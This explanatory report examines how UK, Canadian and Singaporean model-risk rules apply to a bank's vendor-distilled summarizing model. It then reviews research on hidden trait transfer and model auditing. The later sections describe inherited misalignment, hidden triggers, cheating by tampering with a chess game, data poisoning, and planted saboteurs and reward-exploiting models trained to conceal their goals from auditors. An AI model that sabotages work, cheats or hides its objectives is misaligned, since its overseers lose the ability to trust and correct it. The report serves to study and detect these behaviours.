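If the vendor replaces the small model, the case for treating the change as material is much stronger. The bank should validate the new model before use and compare it with the old one. A change of teacher is easier to miss, because the vendor could keep the same small model, fine-tune it on summaries from a new teacher and call the result version 2.1. A bank that defines material changes by version number would probably accept this update without further review.

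SS1/23 sets expectations and is not law, but it carries more weight than the current US guidance. The PRA expects firms to assess themselves against the principles, plan how to fix shortcomings, and keep the assessment and plan up to date. If a bank neglects this work, the PRA can require it to pay for an independent expert's review and can hold the responsible senior manager to account. But these powers apply to the bank and do not oblige the small model's developer to disclose anything.

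### Canada

Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) supervises the country's banks and federally regulated insurers. It published the final version of its model risk guideline, E-23, in September 2025, and the guideline takes effect on May 1, 2027. The 2017 version applied only to deposit-taking institutions.

OSFI defines a model as something that applies theoretical, empirical or judgmental assumptions, or statistical techniques, to process input data and generate results. The definition expressly includes AI and machine learning methods. A model has one component for input, one for processing and one that presents the results in a useful form. For the summarizing tool, these are the complaint, the small language model and the paragraph on the screen. A Canadian bank would have a hard time arguing that producing prose exempts the tool from the definition.

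E-23 also applies whether or not a bank has approval to use internal capital models, so it covers small banks as well as the largest. OSFI expects each institution to rate its models by risk and match its effort to the rating. A bank can consider factors such as a model's complexity, autonomy and effect on customers. A small bank might spend a week validating the summarizing tool and a large one two months, but both would have to add it to their inventories and rate its risk.

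#### A black box with a data history

OSFI added material on third-party black-box models in the final guideline. A bank remains responsible for managing the risk of such a model even if the bank cannot inspect it. This follows OSFI's general position that banks remain accountable for activities they outsource to suppliers.

The guideline also covers data lineage, the record of where data came from and what happened to it. Bank staff usually use the term for data that moves through the bank's own systems. For the tool, that would mean tracing a complaint from the customer's email to the summary, and then to the decision about whether the complaint was urgent. The bank can document this on its own.

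For inherited behavior, the more useful history is that of the training data. Here the trail runs from the sample files to the teacher, from the teacher to its summaries, and from the summaries to the small model. OSFI does not prescribe a record of this kind, but a bank that took data lineage seriously for a distilled model would try to fill in something like the following:

| Step in the tool's history | What the bank would record | Who could supply it |
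|---|---|---|
| The original small model | Name, version, developer and license | The vendor, or the developer's public documents |
| The sample files | Whether they are real or invented, and which products and customers they cover | The vendor |
| The teacher | Name, version and the dates when the vendor used it | The vendor |
| The teacher's summaries | How many there were, what instructions the teacher received, and who or what filtered them | The vendor |
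| The finished tool | Version, the vendor's added instructions and any later fine-tuning | The vendor |
| The bank's use | Which documents staff send to the tool and which decisions depend on the summaries | The bank |

Most of the entries depend on the vendor, but none would require it to hand over the training data. The teacher's instructions may be the most revealing item. If the vendor told the teacher to "highlight anything that could affect repayment", that instruction would be a simpler explanation for the prominence of irregular income than a deep tendency in the teacher.

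Data lineage covers some routes of inheritance better than others. If the small model copied the teacher's phrases or picked up a hidden trait from its summaries, the behavior arrived through data. If the behavior was already in the weights the vendor downloaded, a record of the vendor's training data would not show it. The bank would have to examine the original developer's data, which the vendor may know no more about than the bank does. A bank that reads E-23 strictly could therefore document the full history of the vendor's data and still miss direct descent. To cover it, the bank should treat the original weights as an input with its own history.

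#### Deciding in advance what counts as a change

OSFI expects a bank that uses a self-learning model, which adjusts itself as new data comes in, to set criteria for when the model has changed materially. For example, a fraud model might update its weights every night from the previous day's disputes. Staff must ordinarily approve a material change before it takes effect, but here no one decides to change the model on a particular date, so they have no single change to approve. The bank therefore needs to set a limit on how much the model can change through learning before the bank treats it as a new model.

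The summarizing tool's weights stay the same until the vendor changes them, so it does not learn in this way. But if the vendor gives no notice of updates, the tool's behavior can change without any decision by the bank, much as a self-learning model's can. It would make sense to set criteria for both, although E-23 may not strictly require them for the tool.

A bank could base its criteria for a material change on the model's parts or on its behavior. Under a parts-based rule, any change to the small model, the teacher or the vendor's instructions would lead to a review. This rule is easy to apply and would catch a replacement on the day it happened, provided the vendor announced it. A rule based on behavior would not depend on an announcement. The bank could keep 300 old complaints, run them through the tool every month and ask staff to judge the urgency of each from its summary alone.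 It might call a change material if the judgment differed from the original one in more than 15 cases, or 5 percent.

The bank would first need to know how much the results vary when nothing has changed. A language model can summarize the same complaint differently on different days, and two employees can interpret the same summary differently. If repeat tests of the original version differed on 12 of the 300 complaints, a limit of 15 would produce frequent false alarms. The behavioral rule also covers only behavior in the test set. A new teacher model might change how the tool handles loan files without changing those 300 judgments, so a careful bank would use both kinds of criteria.

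E-23 is not a statute either, but OSFI can consider how well a bank follows it when assessing the bank's overall risk. OSFI also has separate powers to direct a bank to stop an unsafe practice. Canadian banks have until May 2027 to ask their vendors questions they may never have asked before. Contract renewals before then are a good opportunity, because a bank can request the model's history while the vendor still wants the bank to sign.

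### Singapore

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management on October 7, 2026. *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that they apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. This includes generative AI and AI agents, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation. The guidelines therefore cover a Singapore bank's use of the summarizing tool because the tool is AI, whether or not the bank considers it a "model".

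In 2018 MAS issued principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency. In December 2024 it published *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management*, an information paper on its findings from a review of banks. The paper has about seven pages on generative AI and one on AI from third parties. From November 2025 to January 2026, MAS consulted on draft guidelines.

Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reports that MAS's main expectations in the final guidelines are that institutions oversee AI with clear accountability, manage its risks throughout its life cycle, manage the risks of third-party AI, and do all this in proportion to the risk. A firm is accountable for the AI in the services it delivers even if another company developed, operates or provides it, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for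 third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026).

That wording covers companies beyond the vendor named on the contract. For the summarizing tool, one company developed the small model, the vendor adapted it, and a cloud host may run it. The bank is accountable for what all three do. It is less clear whether the wording covers the teacher model's developer, which did not develop, operate or provide the tool. But the bank is still responsible if behavior inherited from the teacher appears in a summary.

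#### What the draft said about vendors and testing

Under MAS's November 2025 draft, as Hogan Lovells' *From principles to practice* describes it, an institution would list its uses of AI and rate the materiality of each by three factors: the impact of a failure on the institution and its customers, the complexity of the AI and its data, and the institution's reliance on the AI, including how much autonomy the AI has. The rating would then determine the controls.

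For third-party AI, the draft called on institutions to assess how transparent the provider was about its handling of key risks during development and deployment. This is useful to ask about a distilled model because the vendor can answer without revealing trade secrets. It could say, for instance, that two people reread 400 of the teacher's summaries and removed the 35 that misrepresented the file. A vendor that had never read any of the summaries would have to admit it or decline to answer.

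The draft also covered vendors that do not disclose enough. Lexplosion Solutions' *Navigating AI Risk Management In Financial Institutions In Singapore* (2026) reports that MAS proposed compensatory testing in such cases, along with contract terms that give the institution a right to audit and require notice when a vendor introduces AI. Compensatory testing means the bank does more of its own testing to make up for what the vendor did not disclose.

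To test the summarizing tool, the bank might write 100 pairs of loan files. Both files in a pair would show the same annual income and repayment record, but one applicant would have a single salary and the other three part-time jobs. Staff who do not know the purpose of the test would then rate how risky each applicant sounds from the summary. If they rate the applicant with three jobs as riskier in 70 pairs and the applicant with one salary as riskier in only 10, the tool has a slant that the facts in the files do not justify.

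This test would be quite good at finding the habit it was built to find, whichever model was the teacher. It would not reveal that the tool plays down angry complaints, because the test contains no complaints. Disclosure and testing are therefore imperfect substitutes for each other. If the vendor names the teacher, and the bank learns that other customers have complained about that model's tone, the bank knows which test to write next instead of having to guess.

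An audit right has a similar limit. The bank's auditors could inspect the vendor's records and perhaps read the teacher's summaries, which would be much better than black-box access. But if the vendor only rented access to the teacher, it cannot grant a right to inspect it. The draft also called on institutions to document AI development well enough for an independent reviewer to understand it and potentially reproduce the results. A bank can do this for its own settings, but it would need the vendor's records to do it for the vendor's training. Even with those records, nobody could generate the same summaries again if the teacher's developer has retired the version the vendor used.

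A clause requiring vendors to tell a bank when they introduce AI is useful in the common case where a routine update adds a summarizing feature to a document system the bank has used for years. If the clause covers only the introduction of AI, it might not apply when the vendor later replaces the small model behind that feature, because the tool already contained AI. A bank should ask for wording that covers a change of the underlying model, a new round of fine-tuning and a change in the source of the training data. The vendor would then have to report a switch of teacher model even if it saw the new version as a minor improvement.

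#### The handbook and the timetable

In March 2026 MAS published a toolkit for managing AI risk, developed with 24 banks, insurers and other firms (Mondo Visione, *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Partners Industry To Develop AI Risk Management Toolkit*, 2026). The main part is a handbook with four sections, on oversight, risk management, the life cycle of an AI use, and the skills and technology a firm needs. Hogan Lovells counts 17 broad recommendations, which the handbook calls "considerations", each with practices that a firm can adapt. The toolkit also includes case studies that show how participating firms put the principles into practice.

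The handbook helps firms implement the guidelines and adds no further duties. A firm with few AI specialists may still rely on it, since it gives a product manager steps to follow where the guidelines state only that controls should be adequate. Four days after MAS released the toolkit, the Association of Banks in Singapore published a separate handbook on guardrails for generative AI, according to Rajah & Tann Asia. Guardrails, which check a system's inputs or outputs, suit failures that a rule can describe, such as a summary that contains a full card number. Most would not catch an accurate summary that is slightly too mild.

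Institutions can phase in the guidelines: Sections 3 and 4 apply from October 7, 2027, and institutions should meet Sections 5 and 6 by October 7, 2028. Digital Policy Alert describes the first stage as covering oversight and risk management systems, and the second as covering life cycle controls and capability. The draft guidelines included third-party AI, testing and data management in the life cycle controls. If the final text does the same, a bank would have to list the summarizing tool and rate its materiality by October 2027 but would have another year to put detailed vendor controls in place.

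This order makes sense because a bank cannot decide how hard to press a vendor until it knows which uses matter. But the bank may then rate a tool before asking about its origins, and if the rating is low, it might never ask. Including the vendor's openness in the first assessment would avoid this with little extra work.

The guidelines are not binding law and breaking them is not an offense, but MAS can consider a firm's compliance when it assesses the firm's risk. Hogan Lovells, writing about the draft and the handbook, expected MAS to look at AI governance in its routine inspections. MAS also plans to consult in 2027 on whether firms need further guidance for agentic AI, which suggests that it sees the current text as a starting point.

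### How the three regimes compare

A bank operating in all three countries could keep one file for the summarizing tool. The file would contain the training data record that Canadian supervisors expect, the comparison with the originally approved version that British supervisors expect, and the contract terms from the Singaporean draft. This would probably give the bank a better chance of finding out that a teacher model existed, and when the vendor changed it, than following any one regime alone.

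The Canadian text gives a bank the best reason to ask about the teacher model, because tracing data lineage leads directly to it. The British text is the only one of the three already in effect, so a bank can use it in a negotiation today. Singapore's text has the widest scope and the latest deadline. In all three countries the supervisor's expectations apply to the bank, so a vendor that refuses to answer risks only losing the sale.

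There is a reasonable argument for leaving distillation out of such texts. Researchers had not yet described subliminal learning when the PRA published SS1/23, so a list of dangerous training methods from 2023 would have omitted it. General terms such as "data" and "material change" can cover a new method without another consultation, but only if someone at the bank thinks to apply them. Supervisors could make that more likely with a single example, such as a sentence noting that development data may include another model's output.

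| | UK: SS1/23 | Canada: Guideline E-23 | Singapore: AI guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | All models at UK-incorporated firms with approval for internal capital models | All models, expressly including AI, at federally regulated institutions | All AI at all financial institutions |
| Vendor opacity | The bank seeks validation to its own standard and checks its own use; low transparency can raise a model's tier | The bank stays responsible for third-party black boxes | The firm stays accountable; the draft proposed extra testing and audit rights |
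| Lineage | Suitable development data and documented proxies | Data lineage | The draft asked for data governance and reproducible development |
| Change triggers | Material changes, including small ones that add up | The bank's own criteria for material change in self-learning models | Controls throughout the life cycle; the draft proposed notice when a vendor introduces AI |
| Legal force | Supervisory expectations, in effect since May 2024 | Supervisory guideline, in effect from May 2027 | Non-binding guidelines, in stages from October 2027 to October 2028 |

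## Experiments on how traits pass from one model to another

A bank that asks its vendor to name the teacher model assumes that the teacher affects the vendor's model. Few people would dispute this for visible habits. Hidden transfer, or subliminal learning, is more surprising, and the main evidence for it is in *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025). *Nature* published the work in April 2026.

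### Owls in number lists

Their experiments with language models followed the same five steps:

1. The researchers gave a model a trait, either by instructing it (to love owls, for example) or by fine-tuning it. This model was the teacher.
2. The teacher wrote data on an unrelated subject, such as number sequences, computer code or step-by-step reasoning about math problems.
3. The researchers filtered out any reference to the trait. In the number experiments, they kept only answers in a strict format, so no words could slip through.
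4. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining data. This copy was the student.
5. They asked the student questions that could reveal the trait, such as what its favorite animal was.

Because training on number lists might itself change which animal a model names, the researchers also trained control students on numbers the same model generated without the instruction. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that students of GPT-4.1 teachers named the teacher's favorite animal or tree more than 60 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for control students. By the count in Bau Lab's *It's Owl in the Numbers*, the effect appeared for 7 of 18 animals in one set of the original results, including cats and penguins but not dogs or lions.

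The researchers then tested a more serious trait, misalignment, using a teacher that gave harmful answers its developer did not intend. Students trained on this teacher's number lists became misaligned, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The same happened to students trained on the teacher's reasoning about math problems, even though the researchers had kept only correct answers and harmless-looking reasoning. Students of aligned teachers did not become misaligned.

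Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment*, created "teacher" models by fine-tuning copies of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on bad advice or bad critiques about medicine or sports. A judge model rated 83.3 percent of the teachers' answers as coherent but misaligned, compared with 6.7 percent for the original model. The researchers then had the teachers answer ordinary prompts on many topics, used another model to remove the misaligned answers, and trained fresh copies of Llama on the rest. These "student" models gave misaligned answers 57.6 percent of the time.

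Some of the ordinary prompts asked for advice or criticism, as the test questions did, so the training data was somewhat related to the test. When the researchers used math problems instead, the rate fell to 25.6 percent, even though the training set was more than six times as large. That is still almost four times the original rate.

Cloud and colleagues checked whether the filters had missed references to the trait. They asked language models to classify the data, gave models labeled examples to learn from, and read many of the examples themselves. None of these methods reliably revealed the trait. This is fairly weak evidence that the data contained no such references, because a better reader might have found them. Stronger evidence is that the same data had little effect on unrelated models. If the numbers carried some ordinary meaning that people had overlooked, a different model should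 have been able to learn it too.

### Why the starting weights matter

A toy example shows how training on one subject can change a model's answers on another. The model has only two weights, *a* and *b*, both starting at zero. It answers a question about numbers with *a* + *b*, and a question about owls with *a*. Raising *a* to 1 creates a teacher whose answers to both questions are 1. A student, which starts as a fresh copy of the original model, is then trained only to match the teacher's answer about numbers. Training raises both weights equally, because they contribute equally to that answer, and stops when each is 0.5. The student's answer about owls is now 0.5, even though it was never trained on owls.

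Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of this. Suppose that teacher and student start from the same weights, and that the teacher has moved only slightly from them. One small training step toward imitating the teacher's output, on any data at all, then cannot move the student away from the teacher. If Δ_T is the change in weights that made the teacher and Δ_S is the change from the student's step, then

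Δ_T · Δ_S ≥ 0,

where the dot means multiplying the two changes weight by weight and adding up the results. In the toy example, this gives 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.5.

The theorem shows that when the teacher and student share their starting weights, the subject of the training data does not guarantee safety. But zero satisfies its inequality, so the student might not move toward the teacher at all. The theorem also covers only a single small step, while fine-tuning takes hundreds or thousands. Even a student that moves closer to its teacher overall may not acquire the particular trait of concern.

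The effect also occurs in image classifiers. In an older experiment by Hinton and colleagues, a student network learned to recognize handwritten 3s from a teacher's scores on images of other digits. In an experiment by Cloud and colleagues, a small student network learned to classify handwritten digits without seeing any during training or receiving the teacher's scores for the ten digits. It learned from the teacher's other outputs.

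The toy example also shows why the starting weights matter. Suppose another model answers the question about owls with *a* − *b*. Training on the same numbers again brings both weights to 0.5, but its answer about owls stays at zero. Real models behaved much like this. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano passed on traits to a student based on GPT-4.1 nano, but not to one based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Transfer between different GPT models mostly failed too, except between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which the researchers think OpenAI trained from the same earlier checkpoint. Product names therefore don't reliably show whether two models share a starting point.

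In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) found the same limit with a skill. They fine-tuned a Qwen model to count letters in a list of words, then used its answers to unrelated instructions as training data for other models. A fresh copy of Qwen improved from 27.3 percent correct to 44.1 percent, while a control student scored 26.6 percent. A model from Nvidia's Nemotron family went from 9.8 percent to 9.5 percent. The Nemotron model could learn the task, since it reached 80.9 percent when the researchers trained it directly on letter counting.

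Because of this limit, some banks are more exposed to hidden transfer than others. A bank that calls a developer's model, directly or through a cloud host, is probably the most exposed. The developer may train a new release on text from an earlier one with the same base, and the bank can see neither the text nor the base. A bank that buys finished software is less exposed if the vendor trained a small open model on the output of a much larger rented one, as with the summarizing tool, because models of different sizes do not normally start from the same weights. The bank is more exposed if the vendor saved money by having a copy of the small model write the training examples.

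A bank that downloads a model's weights also gets any traits the model acquired before its release. If the bank fine-tunes the model, it can avoid adding to those traits by using examples from staff or an unrelated model, and it can record which source it used.

### Visible imitation

Ordinary imitation has no such limit, as the letter-counting result suggests. A student model can learn a habit that appears in its training text, whatever its starting weights.

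The teachers in the Llama experiment are an example. Each learned from about 4,100 prompts with openly bad answers, all on one topic and one kind of task. Together they reached the 83.3 percent mentioned above, and none of the students that learned from filtered material did as badly. Askin and colleagues also found that misalignment spread more readily to new topics than to new tasks. A model fine-tuned to tutor people badly in one subject tended to tutor them badly in others, but its critiques were less affected. If milder habits behave the same way, a slant that the summarizing tool learned from loan files could well appear in its summaries of complaints, since only the topic differs.

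Visible imitation is also easier to find for anyone who has the training examples. The teacher's slant would be plain if its summaries called the applicant's income "a concern" in 140 of 1,000 loan files and experienced staff used such language for only 60 of the same files.

Researchers deliberately filter out this kind of evidence. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) acknowledge that their strict filtering is unlike realistic practice, where the trait would probably appear openly in the data. Laboratory work therefore concentrates by design on the strangest route, in which the trait is hidden in the data, and a validator who reads only about the owl experiments could misjudge which route is most common.

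### What carries a hidden trait

Bau Lab suggested that traits transfer because a model's probabilities for certain numbers and certain animals are entangled, so that raising one also raises the other. Schrodi and colleagues later found that traits still transferred without the entangled numbers. They traced the transfer to a few positions in the data where teachers with different preferences would have written different next tokens. Hiding those positions from the student eliminated the effect.

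Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) examined models' internal activity in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. An instruction such as "You love cats" shifts this activity in a roughly constant direction, called a steering vector. Adding that vector to a model's internal activity can make the model favor cats without the instruction. The researchers found that fine-tuning a student on a teacher's numbers gave the student a similar vector.

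They then tested whether the vector caused the trait to pass. Removing it from the teacher while the teacher wrote the numbers stopped almost all of the transfer. Adding the student's vector to an untrained copy made that copy show the trait too. Undoing the change in the student removed more than half of its acquired behavior, leaving the rest unexplained. The vector also helped predict which traits would pass. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, steering did not change the model's stated favorite animal, and no student acquired the preference.

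On this account, traits don't pass between different models because the models represent the same idea in different directions. The account may be incomplete for more complicated traits. The best single vector Dubiński and colleagues could build for letter counting reached 48.8 percent, while their best student reached 59.8 percent.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* narrows the finding further. Cat preferences passed best with a small LoRA add-on, eagle and wolf preferences with a larger one, and the effect disappeared when the researchers trained all of the model's weights. Blank and colleagues also saw hidden transfer only with LoRA-style training. "Artifact" may still be too dismissive. The original experiments produced the most consistent effects through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose training method OpenAI does not disclose. LoRA is also cheap and popular, so many vendors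 that adapt open models for banks probably use it.

The same work found that hidden traits depend heavily on context. The researchers trained one Qwen student on numbers from a teacher that preferred wolves, under a standing instruction that the student was ChatGPT. With that instruction, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9 percent of its answers about favorite animals. With Qwen's default instruction, it did so in 0.9 percent, below the untrained model's 8.9 percent.

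This fragility is less reassuring for finished software. A vendor will often use the same standing instruction in training and in the product, and that match let the trait appear. A bank that obtained the underlying model and tested it under a different instruction could miss a trait its staff would encounter every day.

### From animals to paraphrases, summaries and triggers

The summarizing tool was trained on prose, so experiments with number lists are only loosely comparable. Gisler and colleagues tested a closer case by having GPT-4.1 nano paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals. A judge model discarded paraphrases that strayed from the original meaning, and a second judge flagged only about 2 percent of the rest. Students of a dolphin-loving teacher named dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than students of a neutral teacher. The gain was 11.1 points for eagles, under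 3 points for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant for owls.

The researchers then had the same kinds of teachers paraphrase insults, such as a claim that dolphins are "vicious bullies". The students' preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points. Approving language that the filters missed is unlikely to explain this result, but the researchers did not have people check the paraphrases independently and cannot rule out subtle differences in meaning.

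*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* includes a test on summarization, one of eight new tasks in which animal preferences passed from teacher to student. The results for summaries were erratic, with a preference for whales passing almost every time and a preference for giraffes never passing, so a bank could not safely conclude much from a single trait that failed to pass.

Behavior that depends on a trigger can also pass from teacher to student. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned teachers to answer in French when a prompt mentioned a woman's name and in English otherwise. The teachers then wrote number sequences containing no names or French. Their students answered 23.5 percent of prompts with women's names in French, compared with 95.5 percent for the teachers, and answered none of the other prompts in French.

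Those students learned from the teacher's token probabilities, which a vendor renting a teacher usually cannot get. With text alone, the researchers needed 4.5 million examples instead of 90,000. The resulting student answered in French on 17 percent of prompts with women's names at one point late in training, and on 8.5 percent by the end. The vendor of the summarizing tool had only several thousand summaries, so hidden transfer of a trigger seems unlikely there, though nobody has tested this exact case.

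The same researchers steered a teacher to cheat at a computer chess game that a model can win only by tampering with it. Students trained on the teacher's number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3 percent of games, compared with 10.9 percent for the original model and at most 7.3 percent for any group of control students. Cheating is closer than a preference for owls to the conduct a bank would care about, because the students took improper actions to complete a task.

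An inherited trait may also differ somewhat from the teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that training on data from a teacher with one preference also shifted clusters of similar preferences. A trait can also show up in another medium. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained students on number sequences and then used them to guide an image generator, which produced the favored animal more often.

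Finally, a teacher can pass on traits without writing any of the training data. Askin and colleagues let the student write its own answers while a misaligned teacher supplied only the probability of each token the student chose. Students became misaligned 67.2 percent of the time, more than when they learned from the teacher's text. Filtering out misaligned answers during training made no noticeable difference. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that traits also pass through a judge model's scores. A bank should therefore ask which models graded or filtered the vendor's training data, as well as which model wrote it.

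### Transfer between unrelated models

Researchers still dispute whether hidden traits can pass between models built on different base models. Tang and colleagues found that transfer between families was weaker but still occurred. In *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, draganover, Bhongade and colleagues (2025) report a clearer case, in which they used normal-looking text to pass favorable sentiment about Catholicism, the UK, New York City, Stalin and Ronald Reagan from one model family to another.

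One objection is that such text still has ordinary meaning, but the meaning is subtle. In the forum discussion of *subliminal learning across models*, a commenter said that gold and Catholicism are fairly strongly associated, and guessed that a capable model could identify the promoted subject from the data more than 20 percent of the time. Gisler and colleagues also note that associations with the subject survived the filtering. On this view, the student models learned from hints, as a reader might come to favor a city after reading a hundred stories in which good things happen there.

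The objection is probably right about the mechanism, which is partly reassuring. If unrelated models can learn from the hints, an unrelated model can also be trained to detect them, which may be impossible for patterns that only one model can learn from. But the student acquires the slant under either mechanism, and the filters failed to remove it. Deliberate tampering is a further concern. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack that worked regardless of which model wrote the data or learned from it.

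Of these laboratory traits, sentiment about institutions and politicians is the closest to a commercial bias that would matter to a bank. A teacher model that describes one broker or one kind of loan slightly too favorably could pass that bias on through hints in its summaries, even to a student from another model family. Using a different base model for the student therefore makes hidden transfer less likely, but the student could still pick up a slant that careful readers would miss.

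### Looking for the trait in the training data

Early attempts to find traits by reading the data failed, but a later method had more success. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, searched for the instruction that would make a set of number sequences most probable. A lower average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gives to each token, means a better fit. The average was 0.523 with no instruction and 0.410 with the teacher's real instruction, which was to love a certain animal. The instructions their method found scored 0.437 on average. Those instructions named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs, whereas most of the standard methods they compared it with never did.

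The search worked even on some data that had failed to change a student. When the researchers changed how they trained students on this data, some did acquire the trait. A vendor that trains one student on a data set and sees nothing unusual therefore has only weak evidence that the data is clean.

For this kind of inspection, a vendor needs the training examples and enough access to the teacher's underlying model to run the search, which rules out most rented teachers. The method also assumes that a short instruction can describe the trait, and it was less reliable when the researchers had steered the teacher's internal activity instead of instructing it. A bank can still request this inspection when a vendor used an open model as its teacher.

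Screening each example for harmful content is a more common defense. In a stress test, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned. Mixing in good data does not always help either. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that harmful data with little effect on its own can create a hidden triggered behavior when combined with clean data of a similar kind. A vendor's statement that it screened its data is therefore useful mainly as evidence that the vendor looked for visible problems, and a bank should give it little weight as evidence about hidden ones. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers still know comparatively little about how to prevent the effect.

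### How closely the experiments resemble commercial distillation

Most of these experiments differ from commercial practice in several ways, and the differences do not all point in the same direction.

| Feature | Most experiments | Commercial distillation | Likely effect on hidden transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Teacher and student are copies of one model | Often different with a rented teacher; may be the same when a developer trains on its own models' output | Much weaker if different |
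| The teacher's trait | Strong and deliberate | Often mild and unintended | Probably weaker |
| Training data | Narrow, from one teacher | Larger and more varied, sometimes from several teachers | Uncertain |
| What the student receives | Text or token probabilities | Usually text from a rented teacher; probabilities are available within one company | Weaker with text alone |
| Fine-tuning method | Mostly LoRA | LoRA or training of all the weights | Weaker when all the weights change |

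Dubiński and colleagues say their results are an existence proof and do not establish how much such transfer matters in production. They think larger and more varied data could strengthen it, partly because that data may overlap with the trait in meaning. They also concede that one LoRA setting that strengthened transfer in their experiments is not standard practice. Askin and colleagues cite a result from a production training pipeline, in which a model had learned to exploit flaws in how its work was graded. Filtering out the episodes in which it did so failed to prevent later misalignment.

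For the summarizing tool, it seems reasonable to treat visible imitation as likely and hidden transfer as a small residual risk, because its teacher was a larger, rented model that supplied only text. A developer that trains each release on output from the last one, however, meets the most important condition for hidden transfer, and no public experiment shows how strongly a mild, unintended slant would pass under its methods. Researchers chose to study favorite animals because they are easy to measure, but a tendency to describe irregular income a little too harshly is harder to measure and may appear in a teacher's output only for certain files.

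Inheritance can also help a bank. When Askin and colleagues used an aligned teacher to train misaligned students, the students' misalignment fell almost to the original model's level with every training method they tried. Students trained by a misaligned teacher never became quite as misaligned as the teacher. The researchers suspect that the models' extensive earlier safety training explains this difference. If so, a well-behaved teacher is a safeguard, and a vendor's test results for its teacher are useful evidence.

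Nearly all of this work covers a single generation, from teacher to student. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls for research on whether traits survive repeated rounds of distillation. The students that answered in French did so about a quarter as often as their teachers. If every round kept a quarter, the rate would fall from 95.5 percent in the teacher to about 1.5 percent after three rounds. A habit that is visible in the training text need not fade this way, because each new student can learn it from the text, and a developer that likes the habit may select for it.

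## Experiments on finding hidden traits by testing

A bank may have to test a vendor's finished model without access to the training data or the teacher model, which may no longer be in use. To learn what such tests can reveal, researchers plant a behavior in a model and ask testers who don't know what it is to find it. The testers' success depends on how much of the model they can inspect and, even more, on whether they already suspect a particular behavior.

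### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team builds a model with a secret flaw and another team investigates it. In the best-known example, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a model the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how its training rewarded it, then trained it further to conceal this. Three of the four human teams that investigated the model identified the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

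Human teams can play a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI agent that played this one many times. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and examine its internal activity. Working alone, it solved the game 13 percent of the time, and it often failed because it got stuck on an early theory. When many copies worked in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42 percent. The internal tools and the training data search were key to solving the game, and a bank with black-box access has neither. These rates may also overstate the agent's ability, since Anthropic used the same game to develop it.

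A later game is closer to the question of inheritance. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, instructed a model to sabotage work at Anthropic, recorded what it did, removed the instruction and trained copies of the model on the records. They made three saboteurs this way and added two harmless models. An automated testing program called Petri then held about 2,100 conversations with each model. A human auditor studied the results for up to two hours and classified all five models correctly.

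The program's reports clearly exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had also observed misconduct by the other two, and its notes on the individual conversations almost always mentioned this, but the evidence was lost in the overall summary and average scores. For example, if 10 conversations out of 2,100 score 9 for misconduct instead of 2, the average rises by only 0.03. The human succeeded by reading the conversations with the worst scores.

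A bank can easily copy that method. If staff rate 500 summaries for fairness, the validator should read the 20 worst before looking at the average. The saboteurs had no training in concealment, however, which made the game easier than it might have been. The auditor also missed a telling sign that the researchers found: when given the opening words "The next time I'm deployed," one saboteur continued with a plan to sabotage Anthropic. Its training examples had contained neither the original instruction nor the teacher's private reasoning, so Treutlein and colleagues suggest that this may have been subliminal learning.

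### How much better access helps

For a broader comparison of methods, Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 behaviors, such as flattering users, agreeing with users who are wrong, or summarizing information in a self-promoting way. Half learned their behavior from documents describing it, and half from example conversations written by another model. The researchers then trained all the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. Before this training, the models often admitted the behavior when asked, so a bank that can question a model freely loses little by asking.

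An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each attempt, it submitted ten guesses, and the attempt counted as a success if at least one was correct. This standard is generous, since a vendor might not take a validator seriously if nine of their ten theories were wrong.

| What the agent had in addition to ordinary chat | Access needed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
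| Nothing | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue | Black-box, with control of the input format | 58.0% |
| Many varied prompts that make the model write the user's messages | Black-box, with control of the input format | 53.2% |
| Many varied openings that the model's answer must start with | Black-box, with control of the input format | 51.6% |
| Records of Petri's conversations with the model | Black-box | 30.9% |
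| A change to internal activity meant to make the model more honest | White-box | 22.3% |

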